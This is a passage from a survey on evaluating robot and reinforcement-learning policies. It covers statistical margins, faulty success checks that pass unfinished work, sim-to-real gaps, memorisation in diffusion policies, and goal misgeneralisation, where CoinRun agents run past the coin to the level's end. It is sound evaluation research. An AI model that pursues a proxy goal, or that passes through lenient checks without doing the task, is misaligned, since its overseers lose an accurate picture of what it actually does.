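Using the 1,000 rollouts to run 1,000 different instances once each gives the best available estimate of the average success rate, with a margin of ±1.4 percentage points for both policies. But the two policies then look the same, because each fails about 50 times and a single run can't show whether a failure was chance or would happen every time on that instance. Rerunning the failed instances a few times would tell the policies apart and takes few extra rollouts. The even policy will pass nearly all of those reruns and the all-or-nothing policy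 will pass none.

All this matters only for claims about new instances. If the 100 instances are the only ones of interest, such as 100 fixed stations in a factory, they are not a sample from a larger set, and the only uncertainty left is the random variation between runs on each instance.

Abuelsamen applies the same reasoning to the claim that a robot hand can handle objects it has never seen. For this claim, the sample size is the number of objects, not the number of trials. Testing 20 objects five times each gives 100 trials, but the margin of error is close to ±20 points. Reducing it to ±10 points takes about 93 objects. This calculation treats each object as a single pass or fail, as the survey acknowledges. If all objects were equally hard, the same 100 trials would give a margin of about ±10 points, so the true margin is between these two figures, depending on how much the objects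 differ. Of the 40 surveyed papers that report tests on unseen objects, half used ten objects or fewer, and only seven used at least 93.

π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of its 1,200 rollouts on RoboLab. The margin of error would be about 2.5 points if all the rollouts were independent, and about 8 points if the rollouts of each of the 120 tasks all succeeded or all failed together. Even the wider margin assumes that the tasks are a random sample of some larger family, but Yang and colleagues chose them by hand. The 28.0% average also combines very different results. π0.5 succeeded in 65.7% of rollouts on tasks that involve counting objects, and in 10.0% on tasks that depend on how an object can be used.

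Averages hide rare failures even better. Suppose one instance in 100 belongs to a type that the policy always fails, such as mugs with the handle turned to the wall, and that it solves everything else. A random sample of 50 instances contains none of that type with probability

$$0.99^{50} \approx 61\% .$$

More often than not, then, the evaluator records a perfect score. Running each of the 50 instances 20 times doesn't change how often this happens. It takes 299 different instances to bring the chance of missing the type below 5%, and about 3,000 for a type that makes up one instance in 1,000. A search aimed at likely failures can often find such a case sooner than random sampling. If the level generator never produces the type, sampling more instances from it won't help.

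### Faults in the success check

These calculations all assume that the recorded passes and failures are correct. But Mensah and Kress-Gazit's reruns showed that LIBERO's checks can pass a robot that hasn't let go of the mug. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked systematically for such faults in three other simulated benchmarks: RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo.

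In their method, a language model reads a task's instruction and the code of its success check, lists separately what each requires, and proposes up to four situations that would satisfy one but not the other. For each situation, it writes a short program to create it in the simulator, using ordinary robot motions where possible, and runs the original check on the result. A second model, which is not shown the code, then judges from pictures of the scene whether the robot has carried out the instruction.

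The search found 61 distinct defects in 49 of 142 tasks. Forty let incomplete work pass (phantom successes), and 21 caused valid work to be rejected (silent failures). The search probably missed some defects, because each task had only four attempts.

One RoboTwin task is to put an object on a stand. The check passes if the object is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and the software has commanded both grippers to open. It doesn't test the object's height or whether the grippers have actually opened. In the audit, the check passed a robot that was still holding a computer mouse 21 cm above the stand. The check for a bottle-shaking task passes a robot that has only lifted the bottle 3 cm. A third check fails a robot that picks up two bottles as instructed, because the code also requires the bottles to be at the centre of the table.

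Such faults can survive because benchmark designers usually test a check on a scripted expert, which always lowers the object before it opens the gripper. In those runs, the object is always on the stand when it is close to the stand and the gripper is commanded open. A learned policy gets into situations that the expert never reaches, where the object can be close to the stand with the gripper commanded open but not be on the stand.

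Song and colleagues repaired the checks and scored the same rollouts of real policies with both the original and repaired versions. The verdicts differed on up to 9.1% of a policy's rollouts. The success rate itself may change by less, since phantom successes raise it and silent failures lower it. Whether they cancel depends on the benchmark. In RoboCasa365, 17 of the 18 defects were too lenient, and in RoboDojo nine of the 12 were too strict. Running more rollouts doesn't correct these errors. If a check wrongly passes 5% of runs, a margin of ±1.4 points doesn't account for that.

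The success rate also depends on the thresholds the designer chooses, even if the code has no bugs. Abuelsamen found one grasping paper that requires the hand to hold the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, and another that requires only half a second. The DexTrack paper reports its method's results under two sets of thresholds, and the success rate for the same rollouts can differ by nearly 20 percentage points between them.

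RoboLab's checks, like LIBERO's, test only the state the robot reaches. In one run scored as a success, the robot dropped a milk jug short of the bin and put an orange in the bin without being asked to. RoboLab therefore logs wrong grasps, drops and collisions separately.

In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine a subtler kind of leniency. They note that standard benchmarks often report success above 95% for grasping an object anywhere. Their evaluation framework, MetaFine, requires the policy to act on a particular part of the object, such as the cap of a bottle. When the grasp had to be on the right part, the best of the seven policies they tested succeeded 80% of the time. The best rate was 68% for pressing a named part and 12% for a task that required a controlled rotation.

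These figures don't isolate the effect of the check, since the tasks and training differ from those behind the 95%. The paper claims that ordinary evaluation overstates ability by up to 70%, but that figure also includes drops that appeared only when the lighting or camera angle changed. Song and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they scored the same rollouts twice.

Pass/fail scoring loses information about failures as well. Xu and colleagues had five VLA policies insert a peg into a hole, and all five completed the task in 0 to 3% of trials. Broken down by stage, the near-ties look different:

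| Policy | Grasped the peg | Aligned it with the hole |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 47% | 19% |
| π0.5 | 39% | 0% |

RoboLab gives partial credit in a similar way. On its complex tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 13.5% of rollouts but averaged a score of 0.44 out of 1, so it often completed a good part of the task before failing.

Graded scores also make it quicker to compare policies. A policy that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both have a success rate of zero, as Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary Success* (a different paper, despite the similar title). In their test, they check the results after each trial and stop once the evidence is strong enough. With graded scores, the test needed up to 50% fewer trials than the best comparable test for pass/fail results. Graded scores can therefore help a developer choose between two policies or find the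 stage that needs work. They don't bring either policy closer to being correct, since a peg that is nearly in the hole is still a failure.

A faulty success check can corrupt a policy's training data as well as its evaluation. Imitation learning often uses an automatic check to select recorded runs to train on. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) points out that a cube placed 2 cm off target, or a peg that only looks seated, may leave almost no trace in the robot's own sensor readings. If the check passes such a run, the policy learns to reproduce the mistake, and the same check will then count that mistake as a success when the policy is evaluated.

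### How closely the simulator tracks reality

The simulator is the task for an agent that plays CoinRun, so its success rate has no added error from a mismatch between simulation and reality. A robot's simulated success rate is a prediction of its success rate on a real table, which is usually the one that matters.

The choice of simulator can change the success rate. Abuelsamen describes two-handed grasps, generated by a method called BimanGrasp, that succeeded 54% of the time in one physics simulator. Another group ran the same grasps in a different simulator, with less friction, and got half that rate. Simulated objects can also sink into each other, because physics engines solve the equations of contact only approximately. The developers of the D-Grasp method noticed that this can raise a success rate, because an object that has sunk into the hand can't fall out. In a study of handing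 over objects, the often-quoted 94% success rate includes runs in which the object passed through the giver's fingers.

Simulation can also underestimate a policy's success rate. One policy tested by the AutoEval project succeeded at the same task in 6 of 50 attempts in simulation and 47 of 50 on the real arm, a gap too large for sampling error to explain.

In *POLARIS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues tried to make simulated scores more predictive by building simulated copies of real scenes. A user films a scene for a few minutes, and software turns the video into a three-dimensional model that looks much like the scene and lets a robot move objects in it. They compared five policies in six scenes, running each policy 20 times in each real scene and 50 times in its simulated copy, and scored each run by how much of the task the robot completed. The correlation between real and simulated scores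 averaged 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

They also tested the policies on LIBERO, after further training on 90 of its tasks. Nearly all of them scored between 90% and 95%, although on real robots they ranged from poor to good, so the LIBERO scores were almost no help in predicting which policy would do better on a real robot. Yet each score came from 4,500 rollouts, which put its margin of error on that set of tasks below one point if the rollouts were independent.

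A high correlation doesn't mean that simulated scores match real ones. If every simulated score were half the real one, the correlation would be 1. Jain and colleagues say that the absolute scores still don't match well. When they varied friction and mass by up to 20% and the robot's controller settings by up to 10%, every policy scored lower, but the correlation stayed at 0.76 or above. The policies they ran in simulation also differed slightly from the ones they ran on the robot, because each was first trained briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes to adapt it to the simulator's appearance. Without that step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately.

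PolaRiS scores also correlate at 0.98 with results from RoboArena, a large real-robot benchmark, and RoboLab ranks the policies in the same order as RoboArena. Both comparisons use the same four policies. A random ordering of four policies would match a given ranking one time in 24, so this is decent evidence that the simulators can separate good policies from bad ones, but fairly weak evidence that they can detect smaller differences.

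Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum V2*, compared success rates directly. They rebuilt five of their simulated tasks with a real arm and ran one type of policy on each under seven conditions, such as a different table colour, with 20 trials per combination. Across the 35 combinations, the real success rate accounted for about half of the variation in the simulated one ($R^2 = 0.49$). The best-fitting line was

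$$\text{simulated rate} = 0.86 \times \text{real rate} + 15.1 ,$$

in percentage points. A real rate of 50% thus went with a simulated rate of about 58% on average, and the line lies above the real rate all the way up to 100%. Some of the scatter is sampling error on the hardware side, since 20 trials leave a margin of up to 20 points. The simulator did better at predicting how much each change would hurt. With every rate expressed as a share of the rate under normal conditions, simulation and hardware differed by 12.3 points on average. Morgan and colleagues caution that all this comes from a single policy on five tasks.

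### Correcting simulated results with a few real ones

Someone with a biased simulator and a small budget for real trials can combine the two. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim. The evaluator draws $n+N$ environments at random and runs the policy on all of them in simulation, which gives scores $f_1, \dots, f_{n+N}$ between 0 and 1. On $n$ of them, also chosen at random, the evaluator runs the real robot too and records the real scores $Y_i$. Numbering those environments first, the estimate of average real performance is

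$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i .$$

The second sum is the ordinary simulated average. The first, which Badithela and colleagues call the rectifier, measures the simulator's average error on the objects that also had real trials. For example, suppose the policy averages 0.70 on 60 real objects, 0.80 on simulated copies of the same 60, and 0.76 on all 760 simulated objects. The simulator overestimated the average by 0.10 on the objects with real trials, so the estimate is $0.76 - 0.10 = 0.66$.

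On average, the rectifier equals the true real mean minus the simulated mean. Adding the simulated mean to it therefore gives the real mean on average, however biased the simulator is. An established procedure for bounded scores then turns the data into a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials.

A poor simulator therefore doesn't make the answer wrong, but it can make the simulated runs useless. With many simulated runs, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the rectifier, whose variance is $\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)/n$. Real trials alone would give a variance of $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$, so simulation helps only if $Y-f$ varies less than $Y$. If real and simulated scores have equal variance, the correlation between the two scores for the same environment must be above 0.5. This is harder than ranking policies correctly, because the simulator has to predict which objects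 a particular policy is more likely to fail on.

In their first experiment, Badithela and colleagues took a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and tested it with about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They treated each object as one data point, averaging its results over five starting positions. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72. With 60 real objects and 700 extra simulated ones, the average width of a 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. By their measure of trials saved, matching that width with real trials alone would have taken over 25% more effort. In a second experiment, with a version of the VLA policy π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was still above 20%. When they left out the hardest of the four starting positions, the correlation fell to about zero and the simulated runs no longer saved any real trials.

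The guarantee requires the real environments and the extra simulated ones to come from the same distribution, which was only approximately true in these experiments. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so the team took the extra objects from an online catalogue and removed the kinds that had no counterpart among the real objects. If the remaining catalogue objects were easier to pick up than the toys used in the real trials, the estimate would be too high. The real trials wouldn't reveal this, because the team had no real copies of the catalogue objects to test.

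## Memorised instances and wrong general rules

Even if the success check is correct, the simulator is accurate and the margin of error is small, the success rate doesn't show what the policy learned, because very different rules can produce the same successes.

### Four ways to get the same score

Imagine training a policy on 100 mazes in which a piece of cheese always lies in the top right corner. The intended rule is to find the cheese. A policy could score 100% on those mazes in at least four ways:

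- It could play back a *fixed sequence of actions* stored for each maze, without checking where it is along the way.
- It could *look up the nearest training case*: at every step, find the stored view that most resembles the current one and copy the move that went with it.
- It could follow a *wrong general rule*, in this case "go to the top right corner", which takes real skill at getting through mazes.
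- It could follow the *intended rule*.

| What the policy learned | Training maze | New maze, cheese in the usual corner | New maze, cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | Succeeds if nothing disturbs it | Runs into the first wall that has moved | Fails |
| Nearest training case | Succeeds, even after a small disturbance | Succeeds where the copied moves happen to fit | Copies moves from a familiar maze and usually misses the cheese |
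| Wrong general rule | Succeeds | Succeeds | Reaches the corner without the cheese |
| Intended rule | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

If the cheese is always in the same corner of the training mazes, a high success rate there can't show whether a policy memorised routes, learned to go to that corner, or learned to find the cheese. Testing it on new mazes with the cheese in the same corner can expose memorisation, but a policy that goes to the corner will fail only when the cheese is moved. The way it fails also helps identify what it learned, since walking efficiently to an empty corner suggests a different rule than bumping into walls does.

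Real networks can mix these behaviours. A policy might copy a stored case where it has many similar training examples and do something else where it has few, so the experiments below mostly show which behaviour dominates.

### Playing without looking at the screen

For years, the standard Atari emulator was deterministic, so the same button presses from the same start produced exactly the same game. An algorithm called Brute exploited this by searching for a high-scoring sequence of button presses and playing it back, without ever using the screen. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) cites 2015 results in which Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games.

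Brute's scores were real, but each came from a single task instance. To detect this kind of play, researchers added randomness to the evaluation. Some varied the starting position, for example by beginning after a random number of idle steps. Others used *sticky actions*, where at each step the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one with some probability, typically 0.25. Sticky actions expose Brute very effectively, because if a stored sequence needs 20 button changes to happen exactly on time, the chance that they all do is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%.

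It would be convenient if they also exposed neural networks that had memorised their training levels. Zhang and colleagues tested whether they do.

### Mazes with random rewards

The agents moved around small generated mazes, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding those with negative rewards. The best possible score in every maze was 2.1. Each agent trained on a fixed set of 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and was tested on a separate set.

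In ordinary mazes, an object's type determines whether it is good or bad, so an agent can learn a rule. Zhang and colleagues disrupted this rule in the training levels by flipping the sign of each object's reward with probability $p$. The level's number determined the flips, so the rewards were the same each time an agent returned to a level. With $p = 0.5$, an object's type gives no information about its reward, and an agent can score well only by recognising the maze and remembering which of its objects are good.

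These are the average scores of the three best agents that used convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, in the simplest type of maze:

| Training levels | Ordinary mazes: training | Ordinary mazes: test | Random signs: training | Random signs: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

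With random signs, the agents memorised 1,000 levels almost perfectly. At 10,000 levels the network began to run out of capacity, but it still scored more than half the maximum, and a larger network scored 1.6. An untrained agent would score below zero because of a penalty for running out of time.

The results for ordinary mazes are more worrying for an evaluator because every agent had a perfect training score, although one had learned nearly everything it needed for new mazes and another had learned nothing useful about them. The random-sign experiment proves that such a network can memorise 10 ordinary levels, though not that the agent trained on them did so. An evaluator therefore can't argue that the policy must have found the rule because it had no room to store the answers.

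With $p = 0.2$, most rewards follow the rule and some are exceptions. Agents trained on 10 of these levels scored 2.1 in training and −0.3 on the unflipped test levels, while agents trained on 10,000 scored 1.6 in training and 1.5 on the test levels. Of the four groups, the one trained on 10,000 levels had the lowest training score and the highest test score, because the smaller training sets let the network memorise the exceptions as well. Choosing among these agents by training score would therefore have ruled out the group that did best on the test levels.

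A large memory didn't prevent an agent from learning the rule, either. On 100 ordinary levels, the larger convolutional network reached a test score of 1.4, against 1.2 for the smaller one and 0.9 for a network with a plainer design. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to convolutional networks applying the same filters everywhere in the image, so that what they learn about an object in one place carries over to others. This suits a game in which an object's value doesn't depend on its position.

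### Why added randomness missed it

Zhang and colleagues used sticky actions and random starting positions in both training and evaluation. In training, these raised test scores slightly, but the agents could still fit random rewards almost perfectly. They were less useful for detecting overfitting in evaluation. Agents that had failed on new mazes still scored highly when tested on their training mazes with sticky actions, random starts or both. Agents trained on 10 levels scored very differently on new levels from agents trained on 10,000, but no amount of stickiness reliably revealed the difference.

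These agents did look at the screen, so if a sticky action pushes one a cell too far, it sees its new position and carries on from there. It has memorised where the good objects are in that maze, and this knowledge is just as useful from a neighbouring cell. In the four-way scheme, sticky actions expose a policy that replays a fixed sequence of actions, but they barely affect one that looks up a stored case.

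A random start within a known maze creates a new starting state but leaves the layout and rewards unchanged. Similarly, in LIBERO's usual test, objects start a barely visible distance from their training positions. Passing this test shows that a policy isn't blindly replaying actions, but the policy may still depend on having seen that table before.

### Thirty cups

*Diffusion policies* are a common way to train robot arms by imitation. The network starts with random numbers and, guided by camera images, removes noise from them step by step until they form a short sequence of arm movements. A typical diffusion policy has more than 100 million parameters and learns from only 50 to 200 demonstrations, so it has ample capacity to memorise them.

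*Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a real robot arm that had to grasp a cup. The training data had one demonstration at each of 30 cup positions, spread evenly over the table except for an empty square in the middle. The trained policy succeeded at all 30. The researchers then changed the scene and measured how closely the arm's movements followed the demonstrations.

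Their *similarity score* compares the path the policy produced, $r$, with the closest demonstration, 1, and the second closest, 2:

$$S = 1 - \frac{d(r,1)}{d(1,2)} .$$

Here $d$ is the average distance between matching points on two paths. If the closest two demonstrations are 10 cm apart and the arm stays within 1 cm of one of them, $S$ is 0.9. An exact replay scores 1, and a path halfway between the two scores 0.5. A policy that blends more than two demonstrations can score lower. If the cup is at the centre of a square formed by four training positions, an even blend of the four demonstrations would score about 0.29.

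When the cup stood between training positions, the arm closely followed one of the neighbouring demonstrations. A policy that had learned to generalise would be expected to blend them. The arm's movements continued to resemble ones from the training set as He and colleagues slowly moved the cup across the empty square or out of the fixed camera's view. When they left the cup in a training position but replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy still produced a familiar grasping movement. Given confusing images, it tended to fall back on the same one or two demonstrations.

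The similarity score measures copying, but not whether the copied movement was the right one. In seven altered scenes, including added objects and different lighting, the policy chose the correct demonstration in five and the wrong one in two. Copying can also succeed between training positions if the gripper has enough tolerance, since a movement recorded with the cup 1 cm away may still grasp it. The policy takes new images and chooses again after each short sequence, so it can correct itself along the way, unlike a fixed recording of the whole task.

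### A real lookup table gets the same score

He and colleagues then built a policy that only looks up stored movements. They trained a small network to encode camera images so that two altered versions of the same image get similar codes and different images get dissimilar ones. The policy stores the code for every frame of the 30 demonstrations. When it runs, it encodes the current images, finds the frame with the most similar code and plays back the movement that followed that frame. If no stored code is similar enough, it flags the scene as unfamiliar.

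This lookup table also succeeded at all 30 training positions. It chose its movements in about 0.009 seconds and used 45.5 MB of memory, while the diffusion policy took 2.65 seconds and used 5.3 GB. A cruder table that compared raw pixels identified the right demonstration every time but completed the grasp in only 63% of runs, so the details of the lookup matter.

A policy can score perfectly on those 30 positions without being able to produce a movement that isn't in its training data, because the lookup table did. The equal scores don't prove that the diffusion policy works like the lookup table internally. The evidence for that is the similarity scores, which come from one short task with 30 demonstrations.

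He et al. argue that memorisation isn't a defect when demonstrations are sparse, because there isn't enough information to learn how movements should vary between them, and repeating a movement that worked is safer than inventing one. For example, if one demonstration passes to the left of a bottle and another to the right, their average hits the bottle. He et al. also tried the standard way to prevent overfitting, which is to stop training when the error on held-out demonstrations is lowest, but the resulting policy couldn't accurately reproduce even its training movements. Zhang et al. had made a similar point about people, who ride a bicycle by a stored routine that works well until someone reverses the handlebars. Relearning to ride can then take months.

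How far this argument goes depends on the size of the task family. Suppose a gripper can tolerate an error of 2 cm and the table measures 60 by 50 cm. A grid of 396 demonstrations puts every cup position within 2 cm of a stored one, so a lookup policy could be correct on the whole family in the sense defined earlier. If the cup has a handle and the movement has to match its direction to the nearest 15 degrees, the grid needs about 9,500 demonstrations. With two cups whose positions both matter, it needs about 157,000, even without handles. Memorisation can therefore be a good solution for a fixed factory station, but it quickly becomes infeasible for a kitchen, where many objects vary in position and orientation.

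### What later studies of diffusion policies found

In a workshop version of the study, He, Liu and colleagues added two simulated benchmarks and described memorising and generalising as a spectrum that depends on the size of the network and the amount of data. Both versions illustrate this with a toy problem in which a network has to generate points along the outline of a star. In the original version, a large network trained on 20 points reproduced those points, and the same network trained on 100,000 learned the whole star. A tiny network trained on 100,000 points drew a hexagon, so it had learned a wrong general shape rather than memorised its training points.

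The 2026 conference version, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, compares three kinds of policy trained on the same data. The diffusion policy again repeated its training movements. ACT, another imitation method, blended them but coped poorly with unfamiliar scenes. GR00T, a VLA policy with extensive earlier training on other data, could blend movements and coped with unfamiliar scenes. In their conference slides, He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues (2026) describe its behaviour in those scenes as a mixture of blending and memorisation. The same demonstrations can therefore lead to different kinds of rule, depending on the network and what it learned beforehand. Copying is also not necessarily more fragile than blending, since the diffusion policy was more robust than ACT in this comparison.

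Other groups have found signs of memorisation by different methods. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) compares a policy's outputs with the nearest training actions, finds little difference, and concludes that diffusion policies trained on typical amounts of data are in or near the memorisation regime. Most research on this subject concerns image generators. *PAC-DP* (2026) reviews studies reporting that memorisation in those models becomes more prominent with less data, larger networks and longer training.

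In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) divided 1,000 demonstrations of a simulated threading task into two training sets of 200 and a held-out set of 600. They trained one policy on each training set and gave both policies the same held-out images and the same starting noise. If both were learning the task, their movements should have become more alike. They did at first, but later in training the two policies' movements grew apart again, and each policy's movements became more like those in its own training set.

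An evaluator who watched only the average success rate would have missed this, because across Sun and colleagues' experiments the average could hold steady or even rise during the later phase. Meanwhile, the policy became more reliable from starting positions it could already handle and lost any chance of succeeding from harder ones. For example, suppose a policy succeeds 60% of the time from one starting position and 20% of the time from another. If more training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0%, the average still rises from 40% to 45%.

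To detect this, Sun and colleagues ran the policy repeatedly from each start and counted the starts with at least one success. In the example, 32 attempts from each start would almost certainly produce a success from both starts before the extra training, but from only one after it. They found the same trade-off in π0.5 when they trained it on 65 simulated kitchen tasks, so the trade-off isn't limited to small policies trained on a single task.

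These results also suggest that π0.5's performance may have collapsed because it replayed familiar movements after Singh and Kanjilal moved its target object 28 cm. But a policy that tried a new movement and got it wrong would fail in the same way. Only the arm's path can distinguish these explanations, and a success rate doesn't record it.

### Running past the coin

In the studies described so far, the policy depended on stored cases. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) instead describes agents that kept their skills in new levels but used them for the wrong purpose.

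Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, the platform game described earlier, where the only reward is for touching the coin. The generator varied the arrangement of obstacles and enemies, but it always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The agents learned to get there reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as competently as before.

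In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" produce exactly the same reward, so what the agent learns depends on which rule the network and the training algorithm pick up more easily. Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the intended one. The reward function was correct throughout and gave no reward for running past the coin.

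The researchers also tested whether the agent had learned to "go to the wall". When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 runs that got that far. During training, the agent had learned from a second network, the critic, which estimated how much reward the agent could still expect. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of the coin made no measurable difference to them. The agent and the critic had thus learned different wrong rules, both of which fitted the training levels perfectly.

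Langosco and colleagues next mixed in some levels with randomly placed coins. When these made up 2% of the training levels, the agents missed randomly placed coins much less often, and larger shares reduced the misses further. An agent that always runs right would fail on at most 2% of the levels in that mix, and on fewer if it sometimes hits a coin by accident. An evaluator who saw a 98% success rate on the same mix might attribute the failures to bad luck, even though only the levels with randomly placed coins could show which rule the agent was following.

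The agents trained without any randomly placed coins missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so they weren't completely indifferent to it. "Go right" is therefore a good summary of their behaviour, but not an exact description of what the network computes.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game with cheese in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agents still went to that corner. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner was no longer a perfect guide to where the cheese was.

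### When is a general rule wrong?

Another maze experiment shows that the training data may not determine which rule is the right one. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. At test time, it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. It learned the right rule only if the designer wanted it to reach yellow things rather than lines, and the training levels are equally consistent with both goals.

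A policy can also learn a wrong rule from something that is useful only as a means to the goal. In the game Keys and Chests, each chest takes one key to open, and only opening chests earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, agents went out of their way to collect keys they didn't need before they opened the last chest.

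Langosco and colleagues point out that varied training can make such failures possible. When the levels hardly vary, an agent tends to memorise simple action sequences, which break when anything changes. With enough variety, it has to learn skills that carry over to new levels, and it can then apply those skills to the wrong goal. Varying the walls and obstacles doesn't help it learn the right goal if the coin never moves.

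They also gave a formal test for distinguishing a wrong goal from a memorised path. It compares how well a trajectory is explained by an agent trying to reach some location and by an arbitrary program that outputs moves. In a small grid world, the test assigned a probability of 0.9999 to goal-directed behaviour for a policy that went to the old goal location, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a path and got stuck when its starting point moved. The correct policy also got 0.9999, so distinguishing it from the policy with the wrong goal requires a further check on the reward. The calculation also requires a list of all the goals the agent might have, which is easy to write for a small grid but not for a kitchen.

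*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tries to make training find the revealing levels itself, using *regret*, the gap between a policy's score and the best possible score on a level. An agent that always runs right has high regret on a level with a moved coin, so a method that seeks out high-regret levels should train on such levels more often, even if they are rare. The study also examines failing agents in a version of Keys and Chests where they can reach at most three chests, so an agent that carries more than three keys is probably collecting them for their own sake. The number of keys carried tracked the failures, which is evidence that the agents were still capable but had the wrong priority.

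### Directions through Manhattan

The wrong rule in CoinRun can be stated in two words, but other policies may give almost perfect answers without following any rule that is easy to state. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks similar to language models on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, east, east". A network that predicts the next turn from the ride so far is a driving policy, and the street map, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, provides an exact standard for judging it.

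Three training sets came from the same map. The first contained shortest routes, the second shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and the third random walks. When the trained models gave directions between pairs of places that hadn't appeared together in training, 96% to 99% of the routes were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the actual shortest route 97% of the time.

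Vafa and colleagues illustrate how such scores can mislead with a version of Connect Four in which columns are 1,000 spaces high and players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, without keeping track of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are almost never full. The legality of individual moves is therefore weak evidence that a program tracks the state of the board.

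A stricter test looks at longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same directions are valid from there. The models often accepted a continuation after one route and rejected it after the other. A perfect map would score 1 on this test. The random-walk model scored 0.50, and the other two scored 0.10 or less. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's directions. It contained streets pointing in impossible directions and others that would have to pass above neighbouring streets. Occasional errors alone didn't explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct routes produced a map much closer to the real one.

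They then introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn, always leaving a valid way to the destination. The share of valid routes fell as follows:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest routes | Altered shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
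| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

In the 1% row, each turn has a 1% chance of a detour. The shortest routes in the training data average a little under 40 turns, so only about a third of rides include a detour. The success rate still fell by 30 points, so most rides with a detour must have failed.

### A correct map, used unreliably

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found that the random-walk model had learned the map. The model had a pattern of internal activity for each intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, this pattern correctly indicated the taxi's location at least 90% of the time on new rides. The model also represented the streets between intersections. Given an intersection and a legal move, a simple readout identified the next intersection in 89% of cases.

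To check whether the model used this map, they edited its activity to replace the taxi's current intersection with another one next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then made the move that would reach the destination from the new intersection. It never made that move without the edit, and it made it 8% of the time when the edit used a random intersection.

The directions implied such a strange map because the model stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns. When the signal for the current position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can override it, and the model gives a turn that would be legal there instead. This happened mostly in unfamiliar conditions, especially when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of those in rides like the training ones and 5.4% in the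 test used to draw the map. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of rides with only legal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

They also re-examined the test with two routes to the same intersection. The model had correctly identified the shared intersection in all 146 pairs they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test. The failures came later, on difficult continuations.

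This doesn't make the policy correct, because correctness, as defined earlier, concerns what a policy does. An accurate internal map doesn't help a driver whom the model sends down a street that doesn't exist. But this case adds a possibility missing from the four-way distinction: a policy can learn the right structure and still apply it unreliably. We therefore can't identify the cause from a bad result on unfamiliar instances, just as we can't from a good result on familiar ones. The cause matters for the remedy, since a model that loses track of its position needs practice on long rides rather than a better map.

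Some of the weakness also came from how the models were trained. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that the original single pass through the data was generally too short for the models to finish learning, and that networks with more layers did substantially better. In Beckmann and colleagues' harshest detour test, a narrower 48-layer network trained on random walks completed 77.5% of rides, compared with 63.1% for the original.

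In the two models trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues found a reliable pattern for only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections. Their measure is strict, and a simpler readout by Vafa and colleagues had found the current intersection more than 90% of the time in both models. But both models also did poorly on the streets and completed almost no rides in the detour test. They did have an internal compass that pointed towards the destination and influenced their turns. Heading roughly the right way and making turns that are usually legal works well on ordinary trips, where these two models had produced valid routes 99% and 96% of the time. The random-walk model, with its nearly complete map, had scored 99%.

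## The argument from success rate to correctness, step by step

A reader who sees a 98% success rate and expects the policy to solve instances nobody has run is relying on an argument with three premises:

1. The policy succeeds often on the tested instances.
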